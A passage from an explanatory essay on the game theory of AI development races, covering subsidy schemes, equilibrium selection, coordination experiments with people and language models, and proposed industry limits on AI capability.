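The cheapest scheme may seem unfair. In an AI race, the developer whose restraint would most relieve the pressure on the others is probably the leader, so the scheme might give the most public money to the company that has done the most to set the pace. If the developers are identical, the government has to favour one of them arbitrarily. Winter (2003), in *Incentives and Discrimination*, finds that even negligible differences between participants can lead to major differences in their rewards.

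*Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (Segal, 2003) shows that a ban on offering different people different contracts reduces total participation when people are more eager to join if others do. It also finds that such a ban typically reduces inefficiency, so lower participation is not always a loss to society.

One alternative is to keep each worker's bonus secret. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) studies an employer that can see only whether a joint project succeeds, as in Winter's model. In the paper's example, two workers have one task each, and the project succeeds only if both tasks are completed. Working costs a worker 1 and guarantees that the task is completed. If shirking leaves a 50% chance of completing it, the cheapest public scheme sets bonuses of 4 and 2. If each worker instead knows only its own bonus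 and thinks it equally likely to be ranked above or below the other, a bonus of about 2.67 each is enough. The total falls from 6 to about 5.33, and the two identical workers receive equal pay.

The advantage disappears if the workers can prove to each other what they were offered. Governments usually publish their subsidies, and AI companies could show each other their contracts, so the offers would be hard to keep secret.

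A more practical alternative is to make each payment depend on what the other developers do. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of two traditions of research on incentives, explains that this can guarantee a single equilibrium without discriminating between developers. It traces the difference to how much the paying party can observe. In Halac's example, the government could promise each developer 2 for pausing alone and 1 if both pause, plus a tiny bonus. Each developer then does best to pause whatever its rival does, and the government pays only about 2 in total.

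If the only speeds in the running example are 0 and 1, this kind of promise can cost nothing. A developer that pauses while its rival is at full speed gives up 0.5. If the government promises slightly more than 0.5 to any developer in that position, pausing is always the best choice, so both developers pause and neither collects. The government must be able to verify speeds and convince developers that it would really pay. Convincing them is difficult when the loss it promises to cover could be a dominant position in AI.

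### Choosing targets for the worst equilibrium

*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) shows that paying extra to eliminate a bad equilibrium is optimal under a wide range of pessimistic assumptions about which equilibrium people will play, not just the most pessimistic one. The extra payment may therefore be justified even when developers might have avoided the bad equilibrium anyway. The result covers games in which a single function summarises every player's incentives, up to a separate weight for each player.

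Chan also finds that if the participants are producing a public good, such as lower risk for everyone, the one who values it least should be ranked first. Suppose restraint costs each of two developers 8. The first to hold back adds 1 unit of safety, and the second adds another 3. Developer 1 values each unit at 1, and developer 2 values each at 2. If developer 1 is ranked first, the government pays it 7 and pays developer 2 only 2, because joining brings developer 2 safety worth 6. The total is 9. In the opposite order, the government pays 6 to developer 2 and 5 to developer 1, for a total of 11.

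When there are many participants, finding the best targets is a hard computational problem. Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, proposes choosing them one at a time, each time adding whoever most improves the worst equilibrium. Wang used the method to choose which households to inform about loans, using data from a microfinance programme in Indian villages. In the 16 villages with strategic complementarity, the estimated gain in welfare over the original choice of households averaged 116%. Even the worst equilibrium under Wang's choices was better than the best one under the original choices. These results are predictions from an estimated model, and the method needs past data on how people responded. An AI regulator would have little such data, but with six developers it could check all 64 possible sets of targets.

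### One lab's restraint and a common rule

Slowing a race through one developer looks easy in the running example, where complementarity is strong, but less promising in Gan's calibrated race between three labs. In Gan's baseline, the research share is 50% and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan holds one lab to a lower share, lets the other two respond, and compares the result with a rule that holds all three to that same lower share.

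| Share of computing power for capability research at the restrained lab | Rivals' share | Probability of catastrophe with one lab restrained | Probability under a common rule | One lab's restraint as a fraction of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Even when one lab almost stops, its rivals only slow from 50% to 35%. By the model's formulas, the probability of catastrophe would have fallen to about 61% if the rivals had not responded. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first lab's own slowdown, and the rivals' slowdown lowers the probability by only about 4 more percentage points.

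A weaker policy that reaches every lab can achieve more. If a month's head start had half as much effect on who wins the prize, all three labs would cut their research share to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

The labs could not achieve the common rule's result with a voluntary pledge. At a research share of 0.06%, delaying by another month lowers cumulative hazard by only 0.0025, far less than the 0.083 reduction a racing lab would need to justify the delay. So each lab would break the pledge and speed up.

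Gan uses this result to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in the model, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. A law requiring the four commitments would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

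The accord could still lower risk if the audits lead to more safety research. In Gan's model, a 25% safety share cuts the probability of catastrophe to 4.1% if a common rule also sets the labs' research share, compared with 53.6% if they race. The model does not measure how well the audits would work. Outside auditors might also make a later speed limit easier to enforce.

Two months after the accord, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a common cap. They want AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI systems become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

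This would cap the level of capability instead of its rate of growth. A developer well below the limit could still go at full speed, but one that had reached it could advance only as fast as the limit rose. If the limit rose slowly enough, leading developers' speeds would drop below the tipping point in a race like the running example. If it rose faster, it would work like the cap of 0.6, which holds speed down only while it is in force.

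The proposal does not explain how anyone would enforce the limits, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese news report. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs. Altman and Brockman also argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI had some experience of that problem. It paused training of its most capable model in September, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has since postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks. In the running example, a pause by one developer has a lasting effect only if its rival slows down before the pause ends.

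## Which equilibrium people play

Removing the fastest equilibrium guarantees a slow race but can require a large charge. A smaller charge would be enough if developers tended to settle on the slow equilibrium when both exist. To predict whether they would, we need a theory of which equilibrium players choose when none knows what the others will do.

### Risk dominance

In a symmetric game with two players, two options and two equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players choose the option with the higher average payoff if each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the idea. For asymmetric games, they multiply what each player would lose by being the only one to switch away from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

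In the build-or-pause game with L = −W and D = −9W, building gains (1 − 10q)W if the rival pauses and (1 − q)W if the rival builds. The average of the two is

(2 − 11q)W/2,

which is zero at q = 2/11, or about 18%. Pausing together is already an equilibrium from 10%. Between 10% and 18%, two sides that trusted each other could both pause, but a side with no idea what its rival will do is better off building.

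For other beliefs, a side does best to pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is at least (1 − q)/(9q):

| Probability of doom, q | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 18.2% | 50% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Risk awareness can therefore matter even when it doesn't change the fastest or slowest equilibrium. If both sides raise their estimate of q from 20% to 50%, the equilibria stay the same, but each side is willing to pause with much less trust in the other.

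The harm from losing the race also affects which equilibrium is risk-dominant, although it doesn't affect whether a joint pause is an equilibrium. Pausing becomes risk-dominant at 14% if losing does no harm (L = 0), and at 25% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. So Hunter Ash's worry about being left helpless is a reason to doubt that the sides would reach the slow equilibrium, even where one exists.

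When 0 and 1 are the only speeds in the running example, a developer gains 0.5 by racing if its rival races and loses 0.5 by racing if its rival pauses, so without a charge neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. Any charge makes pausing risk-dominant, though a charge of 0.048 moves neither equilibrium.

Other rules give different predictions. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that every player prefers. In the build-or-pause game, each side gets −9qW if both build and 0 if both pause, so this rule predicts a pause when q is 10% or higher. The most pessimistic assumption, which justifies divide-and-conquer payments, is that players end up in the worst equilibrium, which means they build at every q below 100%.

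### Slight uncertainty about payoffs

Risk dominance assumes a 50–50 belief without giving a reason for players to hold it. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) supplies a reason using global games, in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. The paper proves that with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink towards zero, repeatedly ruling out dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

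Suppose each side in the build-or-pause game has a private estimate of q with a tiny error. A side whose estimate is below 10% builds whatever its rival does. A side whose estimate is just above 10% thinks its rival's estimate is about equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it sees roughly a 50% chance that its rival will build whatever it does. Building then gains at least 0.45W on average, so this side builds too. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates, up to 18%, where the average gain from building is zero.

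To show that sides with higher estimates will pause, we need to start from a value of q at which a side would pause whatever its rival did. The original game has no such value below 100%, so "always build" is also an equilibrium. Adding a small cost of building creates one. If building costs 1% of W, a side whose estimate is above 99% pauses whatever its rival does. A side just below 99% then expects at least a 50% chance that its rival will pause, so it pauses too. Repeating this argument shows that every side with an estimate above 18% pauses.

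The cost barely changes where the sides switch, but the argument fails without it. The prediction that two sides will pause at 30% therefore depends on both believing that q could be above 99%, and many developers would not believe that.

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the result to any number of players and actions. In their model, which Oyama (2024), in *Global Games*, sets out in lecture slides, each player's signal is the true state plus a small error that is independent of the state. Applied to a race, the main conditions are:

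- Speeds are strategic complements in every state.
- A higher state raises each developer's marginal return to speed.
- In some possible states, the fastest speed is best whatever the others do, and in some others the slowest is.

As the errors vanish, only one set of choices survives. But Frankel and colleagues warn that the surviving set may depend on fine details of the errors, such as the shape of their distribution. A regulator is unlikely to know those details for a race with many developers and many possible speeds.

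The theorem on extreme equilibria is much more informative when a global game has a single equilibrium, because that equilibrium is both the fastest and the slowest. A charge can then only slow it or leave it unchanged. In the build-or-pause game, a charge of 0.1W on building lowers the switching point from 18.2% to 16.4%, so two sides that both estimate q at 17% would switch from building to pausing. Without the uncertainty, building and pausing would both be equilibria at 17% before and after the charge.

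### Public information

The argument depends on each player being unsure what its rival believes. Public information reduces that uncertainty and can bring back several equilibria.

In the running example with two speeds, suppose full speed brings an extra benefit v, which may be negative. If developers have slightly inaccurate private estimates of v, each races when its estimate is above 0. Now suppose an agency publishes the exact value, 0.2. A developer would lose 0.3 by racing alone and 0.7 by pausing alone, so there are again two equilibria, one where both developers pause and one where both race. Here, publishing the value makes a slow outcome possible where private estimates would have led to a race.

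An imperfect public report can have the same effect. If errors are normally distributed and the report's error has a standard deviation of 0.2, a single equilibrium is guaranteed only if private errors have a standard deviation below about 0.13. Halving the report's standard deviation to 0.1 lowers that limit to about 0.034, so better public information requires much more precise private information to guarantee uniqueness. AI developers see the same benchmark results, safety reports and news, so global games may suit secret projects better than well-publicised ones.

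*Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, a July 2026 paper by Dana Golden, studies games in which players are unsure about every entry in the payoff table instead of a single number. It builds on an unpublished theorem by Veiel about two-player supermodular games with single-peaked payoffs. These games can have better-response cycles, in which players take turns making changes that raise their own payoffs, yet end up where they started. Such a cycle can prevent the step-by-step reasoning of a global game from reaching one answer. Under Veiel's theorem, uniqueness fails exactly when there is a risk-dominant cycle.

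Golden proves that no cycles exist if each player's payoff is a function of its own action multiplied by a function of its rival's action. A rival's speed can then only magnify the differences between a developer's options or reverse their order. Unless the developer is indifferent, its best speed is either the fastest or the slowest. The running example doesn't meet Golden's condition, because a developer facing a rival at 0.6 prefers an intermediate speed.

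The condition is hard to relax. Golden constructs a game with a six-move cycle in which each player has three actions and the payoffs are sums of two such products. But a cycle requires at least three actions per player, so the build-or-pause game cannot have one. Games whose payoffs are close enough to the product form also have no cycles.

### Experiments in which the equilibria stay the same

Laboratory experiments can test whether a policy changes behaviour even when it does not move the equilibria. The standard example is the minimum-effort game, which extends the joint venture of Balbus and colleagues to groups of any size. Every common level of effort is again an equilibrium when the cost per unit of effort, c, is between 0 and 1. Raising c within that range therefore moves neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium.

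Risk dominance predicts that the cost of a unit of effort, c, will matter anyway. Suppose two players each choose between a low effort and one that is a unit higher. Compared with the low effort, the higher effort gains a player 1 − c if the other player also chooses it and loses c otherwise. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either effort should expect to gain from the higher one if c is below 0.5.

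Goeree and Holt tested this with randomly matched pairs who chose efforts between 110 and 170, at a cost of either 0.25 or 0.75 per unit. Average effort ended up well above the middle of the range at the lower cost and well below it at the higher cost.

In 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the game with groups of 14 to 16 people, who chose efforts from 1 to 7. Each extra unit of the group's minimum paid everyone twice what a unit of effort cost. The minimum soon fell to 1 in every group. Nearly everyone chose 7 when effort cost nothing. Most pairs who stayed together from round to round reached 7 even with the cost.

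Group size matters because a single low effort spoils the result. If each of 14 other people has a 90% chance of choosing high effort, the chance that they all do is 23%. With four others, it is 66%.

Restraint in an AI race would resemble effort in this game if the least restrained developer determined the danger to everyone. A charge on speed would then make restraint cheaper and could slow developers down even if the fastest and slowest equilibria didn't change. The experiments also suggest that restraint would be much harder to sustain among many developers than between two.

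### Whether complementarity helps people converge

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, tested whether people find an equilibrium more reliably in a supermodular game. In their game, one player's production harms the other. The producer sets the victim's compensation per unit, and the victim sets the producer's tax per unit. The producer then chooses how much to make. Both players also pay a penalty if the two rates differ.

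In the only equilibrium of Chen and Gazzale's experimental game, the producer and the victim both name a price of 16. Changing the victim's penalty doesn't change this equilibrium, but it changes the victim's best response to the producer's price. The game is supermodular if the penalty parameter is at least 20. Chen and Gazzale tried values of 0, 18, 20 and 40. By their formula, when the producer raises its price by 1, the victim's best response changes by −0.5, −0.03, 0 and +0.25 respectively. Each session had six producers and six victims, with pairs randomly re-matched in each of 60 rounds.

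Play converged significantly better at 18, 20 and 40 than at 0. The improvements from 18 to 20 and from 20 to 40 were not statistically significant, so crossing the exact boundary of supermodularity made little difference. This is encouraging for models such as Gan's baseline, which lies on the boundary when the developers are level. The result is weaker evidence about races with several equilibria, since this game has only one.

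Chen and Gazzale also describe an experiment by Cox and Walker on competition between two firms. Some of the games had a single, stable equilibrium, and after a few rounds people played it. Others had an unstable equilibrium in the middle and two more at the edges, and people played none of them. The theory of tipping points would lead us to expect people not to settle at the unstable equilibrium, but it would also lead us to expect them to settle at one of the edges.

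### People in an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them in a race, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which advanced them by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advanced them by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

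An Unsafe choice earned 1.4 more in the current round, whatever the other person did. At the end, whoever was further ahead won a prize of 100, worth £2, or they split it if they tied. Only the winner, or both people in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

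If participants could choose only between always Safe and always Unsafe, this would be a supermodular game. The immediate gain of 1.4 is the same against either choice, so the complementarity comes entirely from the setback. An Unsafe player has less to lose from a setback when its rival is also Unsafe, because it expects to share the prize. Both equilibria exist at caps from about 52% to 92%, and always Safe becomes risk-dominant at about 66%. Risk dominance therefore predicts unsafe behaviour at caps of 10% and 60%, and safe behaviour at 90%.

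The participants did not follow this pattern. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time with a cap of 10%, 55.8% with a cap of 60% and 56.4% with a cap of 90%. Unsafe choices fell between the 10% and 60% caps, where the theory predicts no change, but not between 60% and 90%, the comparison Domingos and Han had preregistered. Domingos and Han added the 10% cap later, after people had behaved differently from their original model.

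This is a weak test of risk dominance because participants could respond to each other round by round. But an evolutionary model that includes such responses also predicts a sharp drop between 60% and 90% when players strongly favour the more successful strategies. To fit the data, Domingos and Han had to assume that payoffs had very little influence on which strategies spread.

The other person's previous choice predicted Unsafe choices better than the cap did. The odds of an Unsafe choice were roughly twice as high after the other person had chosen Unsafe. The evidence about race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest models, being ahead was significantly associated with fewer Unsafe choices in one specification but not in another. Trailing participants also had a practical reason to take risks, since losers could not suffer a setback. These analyses were exploratory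 and show associations rather than causes.

The full game is not supermodular, because the marginal return to speed can fall when the rival is faster. Suppose a race always lasts nine rounds and each participant decides in advance how many of them to play Unsafe. With a cap of 60%, playing two Unsafe rounds instead of one gains a participant about 40 against a rival who plays one, because it turns a tie into a win. The gain is only 1.4 against a rival who plays five, because the participant loses either way.

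With a cap of 90%, even the best response can fall as the rival plays more Unsafe rounds. If the rival plays seven, it is best to play eight and win. If the rival plays eight, winning takes nine and yields only about 11.8 on average, while playing seven and losing yields 15.6 with no risk. A faster rival can therefore make a participant slow down, as can happen to a trailing developer in Gan's model.

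### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models in August 2026. Each model played against copies of itself. The table compares five of the models with the human participants and with the evolutionary model under strong selection:

| Player | Unsafe choices, 10% cap | Unsafe choices, 60% cap | Unsafe choices, 90% cap | Change from 10% to 90% cap, in percentage points |
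|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% | −97.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | −46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | −30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | −21.2 |
| Humans | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | −7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | −1.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | +2.2 |

The three Gemini models took fewer risks as the cap rose, while the two GPT models showed no steady response. Claude Opus 5 came closest to a sharp switch, choosing Unsafe almost always at a 10% cap and almost never at 90%. Its average Unsafe rate of 33% over the first five rounds implies that it almost always chose Safe at 60% too, so it switched at a lower cap than either risk dominance or the evolutionary model predicts.

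Players with similar averages can behave very differently. GPT-5.4 nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did in the first five rounds (54% against 56%), but the other player's last move, which was the best predictor of a person's next move, was a poor predictor of the model's. People also varied far more than most of the models. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, they found human examples in all 11 groups, whereas 95% of GPT-5 nano's sequences fell into three.

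The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. Telling a model that its company's executive was risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In the original experiment, human participants' own attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, barely predicted their choices.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race 22% of the time. The results are therefore better evidence of how particular models respond to particular prompts than of how a strategic player would behave.

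### From the laboratory to AI companies

These experiments are most useful for testing assumptions about behaviour. The minimum-effort games show that people can respond to a cost that leaves the equilibria unchanged, and the AI race experiment shows that a large change in risk may have little effect. Neither result is evidence that people reliably find the risk-dominant equilibrium, or that developers would slow down at the same thresholds as participants.

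AI companies have far more at stake than the participants did, employ people to study their rivals, and can negotiate, all of which might help them reach a slow equilibrium. But unlike the participants, they cannot see one another's choices after every round, and the possibility of hidden projects might make them less willing to trust a pause.

Each setback in the AI-race experiment hurt only the player who had it, so the results also don't show how people would respond to a shared danger. An experiment could test this by running the same race twice, once with these individual setbacks and once with setbacks that wipe out both players' earnings. Domingos and Han suggest further versions with monitoring, commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown, which would test policies more directly than changing the level of risk.
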